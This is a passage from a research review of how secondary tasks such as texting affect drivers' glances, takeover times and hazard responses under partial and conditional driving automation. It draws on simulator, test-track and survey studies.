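Long glances change even more. In fast bends, the modelled chance that a sequence includes a glance longer than 2 seconds is about 9% in manual driving, 26% with ACC and 65% with both functions. These percentages are rough because some combinations of road, speed and automation contain only 30 to 50 sequences. Across all roads, the chance is about 28% in manual driving and 59% with both functions, which makes the odds 3.6 times as high.

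*Multitasking while Driving* (2023), which extends the study to 31,378 sequences, reports that average glance length increased by 36% under Level 2, compared with 20% in the original. The drivers in the original study were employees who knew the cars well. Privacy rules prevented Ebel and colleagues from identifying individual drivers, so part of the increase could come from people who tend both to use automation and to take long looks at the screen.

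### Novice and experienced drivers

Driving experience affects how much drivers change their behavior under automation. In *The Influence of Driving Experience on Distraction Engagement in Automated Vehicles*, He and Donmez (2019) compared novices with experienced drivers in a simulator. The novices had held a license for less than three years, and the experienced drivers for at least eight. In the first phase, 32 people drove manually, and in the second, another 32 used Level 2 automation. Half of each group had a secondary task, so only eight people did the task in each combination of experience and automation.

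Drivers had to find the one phrase out of ten on a touchscreen that matched a pattern, much like searching for a song. They chose when to begin each round, and they expected a bonus of up to $8 for driving well and doing the task well.

In manual driving, novices and experienced drivers tapped the screen at similar rates. With automation, novices tapped 58% more often than experienced drivers and 131% more often than novices who drove manually. Experienced drivers showed no significant change, but with eight people per group, the study could easily have missed a moderate one. Across both groups, glances of over 2 seconds were about three times as frequent with automation as in manual driving.

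One explanation is that novices spend more effort on steering and keeping their speed, so they have more to gain when the car takes over. They may also be worse at judging what they need to look at. However, the novices were about 13 years younger on average, so age could matter as much as experience. The two phases were also about four months apart, and the researchers did not randomly assign people to them.

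### Stopping in time

Drivers who are good at choosing when to start a task can still be bad at choosing when to stop. Ebel and colleagues describe an experiment on manual driving in which people dropped easy tasks when the road became more demanding but carried on with difficult ones. In a study of Level 2 automation, drivers tended to pause the task for an urgent hazard. For a less urgent one, they kept going and switched more often between the task and the road. Switching can work, but only if they have seen the hazard.

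Wandtner's Level 3 cars sounded a warning and showed a red icon, so drivers did not have to notice anything themselves. The warning came when they had about ten characters left to type. Drivers with the preview display kept typing in 65% of cases and those without it in 76%, a difference that could be due to chance. In nearly half of the cases, drivers finished the sentence while driving through the bend.

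Money may partly explain this, since drivers who quit a short sentence lost 10 cents instead of gaining 10. But quitting a long sentence cost three times as much, and drivers continued those less often (63%, against 85% for short ones), though this difference was not quite significant. Wandtner suggests that being close to finishing also matters. People become more reluctant to stop as they get closer to a goal, even when something more important comes up, a tendency psychologists call task perseverance.

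In a later experiment in the same thesis, drivers were much more willing to cancel a visual-manual task at a takeover request than one that involved listening and speaking, which suggests that they knew which task interfered with driving. Early notice of a takeover also helped them stop in time. In a German thesis on Level 3 automation, Befelein identifies the effort of interrupting a task and the incentive to continue it as two features that matter at a takeover.

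### Going back to the task

Much less is known about how drivers decide to resume a task. Ebel and colleagues counted a new sequence whenever a driver returned to the map after, for example, looking up for 15 seconds because of a merging truck, so their data don't distinguish resumed tasks from new ones. They also discarded every sequence in which the automation switched on or off, which is when a driver would have most reason to stop a task and later go back to it.

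Drivers stop and resume a task within seconds each time they glance up at the road. In a study by He and Donmez, experienced drivers looked at the screen 34% more often than novices but made 62% fewer glances of over 2 seconds. The two groups spent a similar share of the time looking at it. Experienced drivers therefore split the task into more, shorter pieces, which would have given them more chances to notice that they should not resume.

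### What drivers believe is safe

Mueller and colleagues asked owners both what they did at least sometimes and what they considered safe, with the system on and off. For texting, the answers were:

| | Super Cruise | Autopilot | ProPILOT Assist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do it, system off | 14% | 18% | 10% |
| Do it, system on | 49% | 44% | 19% |
| Think it is safe, system off | 2% | 3% | 2% |
| Think it is safe, system on | 60% | 32% | 14% |

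Almost nobody thought texting was safe with the system off, and most of those who did it were acting against their own judgment. But more Super Cruise users approved of texting with the system on than did it. Many drivers therefore don't see texting under automation as a lapse, and they may think reminders that texting is dangerous don't apply when the system is on.

The differences between brands could come from the systems or from their buyers. Super Cruise is the only hands-free system of the three, but its owners were also older, while Autopilot's owners were younger and mostly men. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) suggests that marketing likely played a part too, since television commercials for Super Cruise showed drivers clapping along to a song.

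An international questionnaire produced less alarming results. Nordhoff, Stapel and colleagues (2021), in *Perceived safety and trust in SAE Level 2 partially automated cars*, analyzed 1,137 responses from the winter of 2020–21. About a third of the cars were Teslas and a quarter were Toyotas. On a five-point frequency scale, texting rose from an average of 1.64 in manual driving to 1.96 with partial automation, and the share who said they always monitored the road fell from 79% to 62%. Only 22% agreed that they did other activities while the system was on.

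Respondents may have understated what they do. Before answering, they read in the questionnaire that they had to supervise the car and keep their eyes on the road. The researchers also recruited through Tesla owners' clubs and among Toyota staff, who may have wanted to defend the technology.

### Spare capacity or misplaced confidence?

On a favorable reading of this evidence, drivers are using spare capacity. The car does part of the driving, and they spend the time they gain on something else while keeping the overall risk about the same. This is a form of risk compensation, in which people respond to a safety improvement by taking more risk elsewhere. A modest amount of secondary activity might even be useful. *Secondary Task Engagement During Automated Drives* raises the possibility that other tasks help tired drivers stay alert on long, monotonous trips.

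The less favorable reading is that complacent drivers' trust is poorly calibrated to what the system can do, because they base it on how often the system succeeds and not on how badly it can fail.

Suppose a driver commutes with a system for a year, about 300 hours, without a dangerous error. If such errors came at random about once every 100 hours, the chance of a clean record would be e⁻³, or 5%, so the driver can be fairly confident that they are rarer than that. But at one error every 200 hours the chance would be 22%, so the record does not rule that rate out. A clean year is therefore compatible with a system that nobody should leave unwatched, even though it feels like strong evidence of safety. The driver also cannot tell from it whether the first error will be a gentle drift or, as in San Antonio, a failure to avoid a stopped car while traveling at 75 mph.

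Several findings favor the first reading. The Mercedes drivers did not look away for longer in bends when they had only ACC, so they evidently knew which part of the driving the car was doing. In He and Donmez's study, the task raised self-rated workload in manual driving but not with automation, as expected if automation leaves drivers with spare capacity. Participants also recognized the risk. They rated driving with the task about 2 points riskier on a 10-point scale, and automation did not significantly change that. Among Nordhoff and colleagues' respondents, the correlation between trust and doing other activities was only 0.21, so general trust explains little of the variation in who multitasks.

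But drivers can feel less busy without being safe, and other results are hard to explain as good judgment. With lane centering on, the Mercedes drivers gave up nearly all the caution they showed in fast bends when steering by hand, although a steering error there leaves the least time to react. In the owner survey, 48% of Autopilot users had experienced sudden behavior that forced them to intervene, about twice the share among ProPILOT Assist users. Yet the Autopilot users were more than three times as likely to feel comfortable not watching. Tesla owners had generally owned their cars for longer, which would give them more surprises to report, but the surprises do not seem to have made them wary as a group.

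Drivers learn quickly from frequent feedback. IIHS describes Autopilot users who mastered the timing of its attention reminders, and Reagan and colleagues found that some drivers in the Pilot Assist trials multitasked more as the weeks went by. Both fit the idea that people adjust to what they see regularly.

Drivers seem to judge visible demands, such as a bend or heavy traffic, fairly well, but to judge rare system failures poorly because they have almost no experience of them. Misjudging failures matters more for safety, since a Level 2 system depends on the driver to handle them.

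A direct test would vary how often a system fails separately from how badly it fails. One group of drivers might get a harmless drift every ten minutes, and another a single failure to brake for a stopped car followed by hours of smooth driving. If drivers weigh severity, the second group should keep its glances short. The study by He and Donmez was a partial test, because everyone in its automated phase first experienced a practice drive in which ACC could not brake hard enough. The novices then tapped the screen more than twice as often as those driving manually. But no comparison group skipped the failure, so we can't tell how much more the novices would have tapped without it.

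## How much does a secondary task delay taking back control after a warning?

In experiments, drivers holding a phone or tablet when the car tells them to take over start to steer or brake roughly 0.6 to 1.3 seconds later than drivers with free hands. Looking at a fixed screen adds two or three tenths of a second, and a conversation adds little delay that researchers can reliably measure. Drivers need much longer to check the mirrors and work out what the traffic is doing.

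Most of this research concerns Level 3, where the car has to give notice, so only part of it carries over to Level 2.

### From the alarm to a steady car

A takeover starts with a warning, usually a tone and an icon. The driver notices it, looks up, grasps the wheel, works out what is happening, chooses between braking and steering, acts, and steadies the car. Researchers can time some of these stages but have to infer others.

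| Stage | Common measure | What the measure can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the warning | First glance away from the task | Whether the driver knows what the warning means |
| Look up | First glance at the road | Whether the driver has taken in the scene |
| Grasp the wheel | Hands-on time | Whether the driver knows what to do |
| Understand the scene | First look at a mirror or the speedometer | Anything the driver looked at but did not take in |
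| Choose and act | Takeover time | Whether the action was the right one |
| Steady the car | Minimum time to collision, peak acceleration, lateral deviation | Whether the driver or the situation made the maneuver rough |

Takeover time is the most widely used of these measures, but researchers define it in different ways. According to *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles by Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), some measure the time until the driver touches the wheel or presses a button. Others measure until the first deliberate input, typically turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal past 10%. The first definition can give a shorter time because a driver can press a button well before deciding what to do.

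Drivers can respond quickly but badly, so Gold and Bengler (2014) recommend measuring the quality of a takeover as well as its speed in *Taking Over Control from Highly Automated Vehicles*. One measure is time to collision, the distance to an obstacle divided by the closing speed. For a car moving at 20 meters per second toward a stopped truck 40 meters away, it is 2 seconds. The lowest value during the maneuver indicates how close the driver came to crashing. When the driver only has to keep the car in its lane, researchers measure how much the car's sideways position varies.

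Understanding is the hardest stage to measure. *PADA-AD Test* (Schömig, Wiedemann and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulator test designed so that drivers fail if they swerve without thinking. An obstacle appears 8 seconds ahead, and in some versions a faster car is coming up behind in the lane the driver needs to enter. The driver has to notice that car, brake, let it pass and only then change lanes. Four of the twelve scenarios require no lane change, so drivers can't learn to swerve at every alarm.

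### Why the hands come back first

In Zeeb, Buchner and Schrauf's model (*What determines the take-over time?*, 2015), drivers look up, then reach for the wheel and work out what is happening at the same time. The slower of these two processes delays the response.

Suppose a driver needs 0.8 seconds to look up, 0.7 to grasp the wheel, 1.3 to understand the scene and 0.3 to act. The driver can grasp the wheel while working out what is happening, so the takeover takes 0.8 + 1.3 + 0.3 = 2.4 seconds. If the driver has to put down a phone first and needs 1.8 seconds to grasp the wheel, the takeover takes 0.8 + 1.8 + 0.3 = 2.9 seconds. This is only 0.5 seconds longer, although the driver grasps the wheel 1.1 seconds later.

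Zeeb and colleagues tested 89 people in a Daimler simulator. Those whose glance patterns suggested poor monitoring of the road reacted later to the emergency and more often did the wrong thing, but they had their hands and feet ready as quickly as the others. The researchers concluded that takeover time depends on thinking rather than movement. Whether this holds probably depends on the task, since someone with a tablet in both hands has more to do before steering.

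In *Takeover Times in Highly Automated Driving (Level 3)*, Kuehn, Vogelpohl and Vollrath (2017) report a large gap between drivers' readiness and their understanding. Sixty people drove a simulated car on a German motorway, and some played Tetris on a tablet while the car drove itself at up to 120 km/h.

| Reaction after the warning | Time by which 90% of the Tetris players had done it |
|---|---|
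| First look at the road | 3–4 s |
| Hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals | 6–7 s |
| Automation switched off | 7–8 s |
| First look at a mirror and at the speedometer | 12–15 s |

These times are long partly because they describe the slower drivers rather than the average, and partly because the car kept driving safely in the meantime. If the driver didn't take over within 10 seconds, the car stopped by itself, which happened with a few drivers.

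Drivers coming out of automation checked their mirrors and speedometer up to 5 seconds later than people who had been driving manually. But when something critical happened right after the warning, they braked as promptly as the manual drivers. An incomplete picture of the traffic therefore does not always slow braking, although it could make a lane change dangerous.

### Five seconds or seven

The time budget is the time between a takeover request and the moment the car reaches its limit. *“Take over!” How long does it take to get the driver back* (Gold, Damböck and colleagues, 2013) compared budgets of 5 and 7 seconds in a BMW simulator. The participants were company employees, who were told that the automation was flawless and needed no monitoring. They did a visual search task on a tablet, which half of them held and half used in a mount on the center console.

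After about 14 minutes at up to 120 km/h, the car ahead swerved out of the lane and revealed a crash. At the same moment, a tone and an icon signaled the driver to take over. The middle lane was free, so the driver could brake or change lanes. A separate group drove the whole route manually, without a secondary task or a warning.

| | 5-second budget | 7-second budget |
|---|---|---|
| First look at the road | 0.7 s | 0.9 s |
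| Hands on the wheel | 1.5 s | 1.8 s |
| First deliberate braking | 2.06 s | 3.10 s |
| First deliberate steering | 2.27 s | 3.65 s |
| Average peak acceleration after automation | 6.8 m/s² | 5.7 m/s² |
| Average peak acceleration in manual driving | 2.9 m/s² | 1.8 m/s² |

The first two rows are from the summary by Zeeb and colleagues. Peak acceleration combines braking and swerving, and a high value means a rough maneuver that uses much of the tires' grip.

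Drivers given 7 seconds of warning instead of 5 braked about 1 second later, which left them half of the extra time for the maneuver. Even so, their maneuvers were about three times as violent as those of manual drivers with the same 7 seconds. In both groups, only a minority looked over their shoulder before changing lanes. Three drivers given 5 seconds stopped unnecessarily or swerved onto the hard shoulder.

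A simplified calculation shows why a second matters. If a driver travelling at speed v has a time budget T and starts braking after t seconds, stopping before the obstacle requires a steady deceleration of

v / (2 × (T − t))

At 120 km/h (33.3 m/s), a driver who starts braking at the average time in the table must decelerate at 5.7 m/s² to stop in time with the 5-second budget, and at 4.3 m/s² with the longer one. If a handheld device delayed braking by another 1.3 seconds in the 5-second case, the driver would have to decelerate at about 10 m/s², which is at or beyond the limit for most cars on a dry road.

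Everyone in the automated group did the tablet task, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the difference from manual driving came from the tablet. The tablet's position made no significant difference. The groups were also small. Gold and colleagues analyzed 28 people who had used automation and 13 who had driven manually, only five of whom had the 5-second budget.

### What 129 experiments add up to

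*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies yielded 520 average takeover times, one for each group or condition. Their mean was 2.72 seconds, and they ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

The researchers estimated the effect of a task in two ways. They averaged the differences between conditions within the same experiment, and they fitted a statistical model to all 520 averages that adjusted for factors such as urgency and type of warning. The model's baseline is a takeover time of 2.15 seconds, for an urgent Level 3 takeover after an audible warning, during a visual task on a fixed device.

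| Change | Difference within experiments | Difference in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Holding a device | +1.33 s | +0.56 s |
| Doing a visual task without holding a device | +0.29 s | +0.20 s |
| More time, or a less urgent situation | +1.35 s | +1.28 s |
| Taking over for the second time | −1.00 s | Not included |

The two estimates for a handheld device differ by more than a factor of two. The comparison within experiments isolates the device's effect better, but each figure in that column comes from at most 17 studies. The model uses far more data, though it can't adjust for everything that differed between laboratories. In the model, a driver who looks at a handheld device needs 0.76 seconds longer to take back control than one with no visual task and free hands. At 70 mph, the car covers 24 meters in that time.

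Urgency changes takeover time at least as much as using a phone does, because drivers with time to spare use it to check the mirrors or adjust their seat. A long takeover time is therefore not necessarily a problem, unless a secondary task has used up time the driver needed.

The effect of practice is a reason for caution about the averages. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people went through several conditions, so most of the takeovers in those studies were not the driver's first. On the road, a driver may go months between urgent takeovers. But people in a simulator know they can't get hurt and may hurry less. The averages also leave out drivers who never responded, and the slowest drivers are the most likely to crash.

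A later meta-analysis by Weaver and DeLucia (2020), *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Takeover Performance During Conditionally Automated Driving*, covers 51 experiments and considers both the timing and quality of takeovers. It is limited to Level 3 automation, as Shi and Bengler (2022) point out. Secondary tasks made takeovers worse, particularly when they needed the same resources as driving, such as vision in the case of reading. Giving drivers extra information during the takeover did not measurably help.

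### Does a conversation matter?

Liang and colleagues summarize an experiment in which Körber and others compared drivers having a phone conversation with drivers who had no task. Across two age groups and three levels of traffic, the conversation changed average takeover time by between −0.16 and +0.38 seconds. Going from light to heavy traffic added about 0.9 seconds.

*The impact of N-back-induced mental workload and time budget on takeover performance* (Goodridge, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) tested how a demanding mental task affects drivers taking over from a hands-free Level 2 system. In the Leeds simulator, 37 people followed a car on a motorway at 70 mph. On one drive they only watched the road, and on the other they also did a spoken memory task. In the critical events, the car ahead braked just as a warning sounded, leaving 3 or 5 seconds before a collision.

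The memory task had no consistent effect on how fast drivers responded. They braked after 1.16 seconds with the shorter time budget and 1.28 seconds with the longer one, and put their hands on the wheel after 1.29 and 1.43 seconds. Their lane position varied more after the more urgent events, with a standard deviation of 36 cm rather than 25 cm.

This fits the idea that braking for a car ahead is so well practiced that it needs little thought. Goodridge and colleagues suggest that mental load could do more harm when the driver has to make a decision, such as whether to change lanes. Their participants went through up to 20 takeovers, and the analysis left out collisions, so it could have missed a rare but serious effect of the memory task.

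### Should the car give drivers more time?

Goodridge and colleagues cite two analyses in which each extra second of time budget lengthened the driver's response, by 0.27 seconds in one and 0.33 in the other. That left about 0.7 seconds of each extra second for the maneuver itself, compared with only about half a second in the BMW experiment.

Liang and colleagues argue that giving drivers more time to take over helps only up to a point. If a warning comes very early, the driver may see no reason for it and treat it as a false alarm. They propose that each warning give the driver the time probably needed to take over, plus a buffer. A driver holding a tablet in heavy traffic would then get an earlier warning than one watching an empty road.

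The case for a minimum time budget is stronger than the case for a maximum. Liang and colleagues describe the benefit of a longer budget as an inverted U, but they drew this qualitative pattern from many different experiments, and it does not show where the peak is. Weaver and DeLucia found only weak evidence that shorter budgets make takeovers worse. A fixed budget also has to give slow drivers enough time, and takeover times typically have a long tail.

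Gomaa, Engel and colleagues (2025), in *Your Interface, Your Control*, looked for rules that an adaptive system could follow. In one simulator study, 37 people had 4, 8 or 12 seconds to take back control. In another, 29 people saw the request to take over either on the windshield or on a tablet beside the wheel. Participants typed text or did a visual search while the car drove through the countryside or a city.

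The researchers recommend longer budgets and windshield displays for harmless takeovers in complex surroundings, and shorter budgets and the lower display for hazards in simple surroundings. The advice on displays is plausible because drivers looking down at a task may well miss a message on the windshield. The advice on shorter budgets needs more care, because a shorter budget makes drivers respond faster but usually leaves them less time once they have responded. These studies also measured takeover time up to the press of a button, which is weak evidence that the driver understood the hazard.

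These rules also come from comparing preset conditions. The next step would be to give some drivers a system that applies the rules and others a fixed budget, then compare how well the two groups avoid the hazard.

### Where drivers look when the automation stops

Drivers who look back at the road after a warning may look away again. In *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes*, Cai, Demir and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 34 people in a simulated Level 3 car. Participants had no secondary task. In manual driving they looked mainly at the road, but under automation they spent long periods looking at a tablet showing the car's status and upcoming events. During takeovers their attention moved between the road and the displays.

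Cai and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Pipkorn and others, in which drivers directed 75% of their gaze at the road when driving manually and 41% with automation on. After a takeover request, the share on the instruments rose to 40% and then fell back.

The same thing happens on public roads with Level 2. Between April 2018 and May 2019, researchers recorded 14 people from the Boston area who each drove a 2018 Cadillac CT6 with Super Cruise for a month. Over 5,514 miles in hands-free mode, the system switched itself off 265 times, or about once every 21 miles. The researchers analyzed 187 of these in detail.

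| Where drivers looked | 10 seconds before | 10 seconds after |
|---|---|---|
| Road | 80% | 69% |
| Instrument panel | 6% | 24% |
| Center screen or lap | 8% | 3% |

Drivers evidently put their secondary tasks aside, since glances at the center screen and lap fell by more than half. But they then looked at the instrument panel, probably to find out what had happened. In 89% of the events, only the automated steering switched off and adaptive cruise control (ACC) stayed on, so drivers had to work out which function they needed to take over.

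Most drivers had at least one hand on the wheel within 1.5 seconds of the warning, but their glances at the road did not start to recover until 6.1 seconds after it. A car at 70 mph travels about 190 meters in 6.1 seconds. A hands-on sensor would have registered a successful takeover several seconds before drivers' glances at the road started to recover.

Drivers with both hands off the wheel took 2.4 seconds to resume steering, and those with a hand already on it took 1.8. Super Cruise kept centering the car until the driver resumed steering, so the extra 0.6 seconds were less dangerous than they would be in a car that stops steering as soon as it gives the warning. Drivers chose where to put their hands, so those holding the wheel may have responded faster partly because they were already expecting trouble.

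### What carries over to Level 2

Only 62 of the 520 average takeover times collected by Zhang and colleagues come from Level 2. Their mean is 2.14 seconds, compared with 2.80 at higher levels. In the model, which adjusts for urgency, tasks and warnings, Level 2 takeovers are still about half a second faster, at 1.62 seconds compared with 2.15. This makes sense if participants in Level 2 experiments were watching the road as instructed. An owner who texts with the system on may respond more like a Level 3 driver.

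Supervising the automation does not fully remove the delay either. Kuehn and colleagues had one group monitor it without a secondary task, as Level 2 requires. Within about 2.5 seconds of the warning, 90% of this group had their hands on the wheel, far sooner than the Tetris players. But they still generally reacted more slowly than people who had been driving manually, even though each automated drive lasted only about five minutes.

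Handheld devices should also delay drivers in Level 2 cars, since a driver has to put down a phone in either kind of car. Drivers are also likely to grasp the wheel before they understand the traffic. The time budgets do not apply to Level 2, because the car may give no warning. With no alarm to interrupt the task, the delay depends on when the driver next looks up and recognizes that something is wrong.

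## Do busy drivers miss hazards that the car does not announce?

Busy drivers are slower to notice the early signs of a hazard and less often ready to respond. But drivers with no secondary task also respond late when a Level 2 system is on. In one set of test-track experiments, more than a quarter of drivers crashed into an obstacle in plain view, mostly because they expected the car to avoid it or realized too late that it would not.

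When the car gives no warning, the driver has to find the hazard, recognize that the car will not handle it, and then act. A takeover request leaves the driver with much less to do in the first two steps. Manual driving does not involve the second step, because the driver does not expect the car to handle hazards.

*Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons why a car might give the driver no warning. The car may have reached a limit that the manufacturer has declared, such as not detecting objects in the lane, or it may have malfunctioned. Both are silent failures in the broad sense of the term.

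Drivers often meet these limits in heavy traffic. AAA (2025), the American motoring organization, tested new cars for an average of 342 miles each and recorded a notable event every 3.2 miles. Drivers had to intervene in 85% of these events. The most common problem was a poor response to another vehicle cutting in. But the cars averaged only about 21 mph. A stopped car on a fast, quiet highway is much rarer and gives the driver far less time to react.

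### What a 2-second glance costs

At 70 mph, a car covers about 31 meters a second. Suppose a stopped car comes into view just as the driver looks down at a phone for 2 seconds. The driver then needs 1.5 seconds to look up, recognize the problem and press the brake. The car slows at 7 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road.

| What happens | Time | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Driver looks at the phone | 2.0 s | 63 m |
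| Driver looks up, recognizes the hazard and brakes | 1.5 s | 47 m |
| Car slows to a stop | 4.5 s | 70 m |
| Total | 8.0 s | 180 m |

If the stopped car is 180 meters away, the driver just manages to stop. If the driver spends one more second looking at the phone or waiting to see whether the automation will brake, the driver's car hits it at about 47 mph.

### Do busy drivers see trouble coming?

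Drivers can often predict a hazard before it appears. A car closing in on a slow truck in the right lane will probably move into the left lane, so a driver there can slow down before the car signals. *Anticipatory Driving in Automated Vehicles* (He, DeGuzman and Donmez) used four situations of this kind to test whether a secondary task interferes with anticipation.

Their 32 participants were the people from the automated phase of He and Donmez's simulator study, half of whom had the touchscreen search task. The researchers measured when drivers first looked at the early cues, such as the shrinking gap behind the truck. They also recorded whether, before the event began, drivers braked, lowered the set speed, or prepared to respond. Moving a foot to the pedal or holding a finger over the button that switches the automation off counted as preparation.

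Drivers with the task first looked at the cues an average of 2.7 seconds later than drivers without it, enough time for a car at 60 mph to travel 72 meters. The share of time they spent looking at the cues was also 16 percentage points lower, and their odds of acting or preparing were about a third as high (odds ratio 0.34, 95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.86).

The 2.7-second figure is imprecise. When a driver never looked at a cue, the researchers entered the full length of the period before the event, which averaged 8 to 14 seconds depending on the situation, so the average mixes late looks with missed cues. The paper gives a confidence interval of 1.7 to 3.7 seconds, but its test statistic implies a wider one of roughly 0.5 to 4.9 seconds.

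Busy drivers still paid some attention to the traffic, as their rate of long glances at the touchscreen fell by 35% once the cues were visible. The task seems to have reduced preparation more than action, since the two groups did not differ significantly when the researchers counted only actions such as braking. The automation could handle all four events, so a driver who did nothing came to no harm. But participants did not know this, and they had all experienced a failure during practice.

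*The Effect of Driving Automation on Drivers' Anticipatory Glances* (He, Kanaan and Donmez, 2021) compared these 32 people with the 32 who had driven manually through the same situations, to separate the effect of automation from that of distraction. The table gives the differences in share of time, in percentage points.

| Comparison | Looking at early cues | Looking at the road and mirrors |
|---|---|---|
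| Automation against manual driving, no task | 10 more | No significant difference |
| Automation against manual driving, with the task | No significant difference | 11 less |
| Task against no task, manual driving | No significant difference | 27 less |
| Task against no task, automation | 13 less | 46 less |

Automation seems to have given drivers spare attention. Drivers without a task used some of it to watch the traffic, while the others used it for the touchscreen. The benefit may not last, because each drive took only about five minutes and participants knew researchers were tracking their eyes. Distraction also does harm without automation. The same paper cites an earlier simulator study in which distracted drivers seldom changed lanes to avoid a critical event, especially when driving manually.

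### Seeing a hazard early but responding late

Drivers who see a hazard in time may still respond too late. In *Is Drivers' Situation Awareness Influenced by a Fully Automated Driving Scenario?*, Merat and Jamson (2009) had 39 people drive a simulated route both manually and with automation. In one event, a traffic light ahead changed from amber to red. According to He, DeGuzman and Donmez, participants braked before the car in front when driving manually, but only after it when using automation. The experiment did not compare busy drivers with idle ones.

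The simulated car also sounded an alarm when a collision was imminent, and drivers using automation tended to respond only once they heard it. Road Safety Knowledge Centre's *How do drivers behave in a highly automated car?* suggests that these drivers may have been less aware of the situation or may have been relying on the alarm. If they were relying on it, a warning system that usually works could make drivers slower to respond when it fails to sound.

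*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) measured separately whether drivers saw hazards and whether they responded to them. In a Leeds simulator, 48 people with no secondary task drove through a town at 30 mph, manually and with a hands-free system, by day and after dark. The researchers told them that the system could not detect or respond to any hazard.

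Drivers looked at most hazards as early with automation as without it, but they responded later when using automation. The table gives the average time of the first braking or steering response, relative to the moment a potential hazard became a real one, for example when a pedestrian began to cross.

| Hazard | Manual driving | Hands-free Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian from the left | 0.58 s before | 0.39 s after |
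| Pedestrian from the right | 0.02 s after | 0.66 s after |
| Oncoming car turning across the road | 1.64 s before | 0.59 s before |

At 30 mph, a car travels 9 to 14 meters during these delays of 0.6 to 1.0 seconds. In other events, the pedestrian stopped at the edge of the road, and drivers were more likely to slow down or steer in response when driving manually than when using automation.

Drivers saw pedestrians coming from the left about half a second later at night, but they did not respond significantly later to the hazards that became real. The effect of automation was no worse at night than during the day. However, every session took place between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m., so the experiment tested the effect of poor light, not tiredness.

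Some of the delay under automation may come from the instructions to keep the system on as much as possible, since braking early for a pedestrian who might not cross would have switched it off. Participants also had to move their hands to the wheel before they could steer. But they knew the car would not brake for anyone, while owners often have more reason to hope it will.

Detection may also get worse on drives longer than these, which lasted about nine minutes with an event roughly every minute. Lee and colleagues cite a 40-minute experiment by Greenlee and others in which drivers' ability to tell hazards from harmless events declined more under Level 2 than in manual driving. *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* (Downes, 2025) describes a Macquarie University study in which people using automation were slower to recognize hazards and overestimated how ready they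 were to respond.

A long phone conversation may use up the attention that automation frees. In *Mental workload accumulation effect of mobile phone distraction in L2 autopilot mode* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2022), 58 student drivers answered questions over a hands-free phone at intervals during an hour in a simulator. They also had to brake whenever a picture of a pedestrian appeared. Over the hour, mental workload under automation converged with that in manual driving. Everyone took the calls, so the experiment cannot show how drivers would have coped without them.

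### Eyes on the threat, hands on the wheel

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) provides the strongest evidence that looking at the road is not enough. It reports three experiments with 106 Volvo employees on a Swedish test track. Participants had to supervise a 2016 Volvo XC90 whose experimental software steered and kept its distance almost flawlessly. They had no secondary task.

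Each participant followed another car at up to 70 km/h for half an hour. That car then swerved to reveal an inflatable car or a full garbage bag in the lane, about 3 seconds ahead. The object was also briefly visible from a bend about 11 seconds before participants reached it.

In the first experiment, 30 people got short instructions to supervise and no attention reminders. Eleven looked away from the road for more than 8 seconds at a stretch, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared. The car braked by itself, and only one person steered before it did.

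In the other two experiments, the car neither braked nor gave a warning. The 16 people in the second experiment read a two-page manual that described the car's limits and their own responsibility. The 60 people in the third had half an hour of training, including an explanation that the car might not detect obstacles in the road. Everyone got reminders to look ahead, and half the third group also got reminders to hold the wheel.

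| Preparation | Reminders | Obstacle | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Eyes | Bag | 5 of 16 |
| Training | Eyes | Bag | 4 of 15 |
| Training | Eyes | Car | 3 of 15 |
| Training | Eyes and hands | Bag | 4 of 15 |
| Training | Eyes and hands | Car | 5 of 15 |

Of the 76 people, 21 (28%) crashed, even though they had been watching the road. Between 15 and 10 seconds before the obstacle, people in these two experiments looked ahead 93% of the time, compared with 76% in the first experiment. Pipkorn and colleagues reanalyzed the videos and found that all but one of the 76 kept their eyes on the road throughout the last 2 seconds. Seven of the nine people in the hands-on group who crashed already had their hands on the wheel 15 seconds before the collision.

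In interviews afterward, most of those who crashed said they had realized too late that they needed to act, or had trusted the car. One said, "I thought that the car would brake or stop." Of the 46 people who reported high trust in the car's ability to handle the situation, 21 crashed, compared with none of the 26 who reported low trust.

The timing of their reactions supports this account. People with high trust and people with low trust first showed surprise at nearly the same time, 7.6 and 7.3 seconds before reaching the obstacle. But those with high trust did not steer until 1.1 seconds before it, compared with 1.9 seconds for those with low trust. About half of those who crashed never steered.

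The 28% figure may not hold on public roads. Participants worked for the company that built the car, two researchers rode with them, and there was no other traffic. Some said hitting the object would probably not have been dangerous. Participants also rated their trust after the event, so a crash could have influenced their answers. Nobody drove manually, so the experiments cannot show how many people would have hit the object without automation. They do show that careful instruction and a steady gaze did not prevent every crash.

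### What a gaze check leaves out

A camera that checked only whether these drivers were looking ahead would have classified nearly all of them as attentive in the last seconds before the crash, even though some of them expected the car to steer around the obstacle. Getting drivers to look back at the road therefore helps them find the hazard, but it may not correct their mistaken expectation that the car will avoid it.

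Gaze over a longer period is more informative. Tivesten, Victor and colleagues (2019), in *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction*, analyzed the full half-hour drives of 54 of the participants. People were more likely to crash if they had looked at the road too little, responded slowly to reminders, or kept their gaze unusually concentrated on the road ahead. An algorithm that combined all three patterns was very good at identifying who crashed, but it still needs to be tested on new drivers in ordinary traffic.

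The most common of these patterns was too little attention to the road, which Pipkorn and colleagues report for 70% of those who crashed. Gaze monitoring could therefore have identified many of them before the obstacle appeared. But a rule that penalizes only looking away would miss the people who stared straight ahead, and might rate them as the best supervisors.

### When does holding the wheel help?

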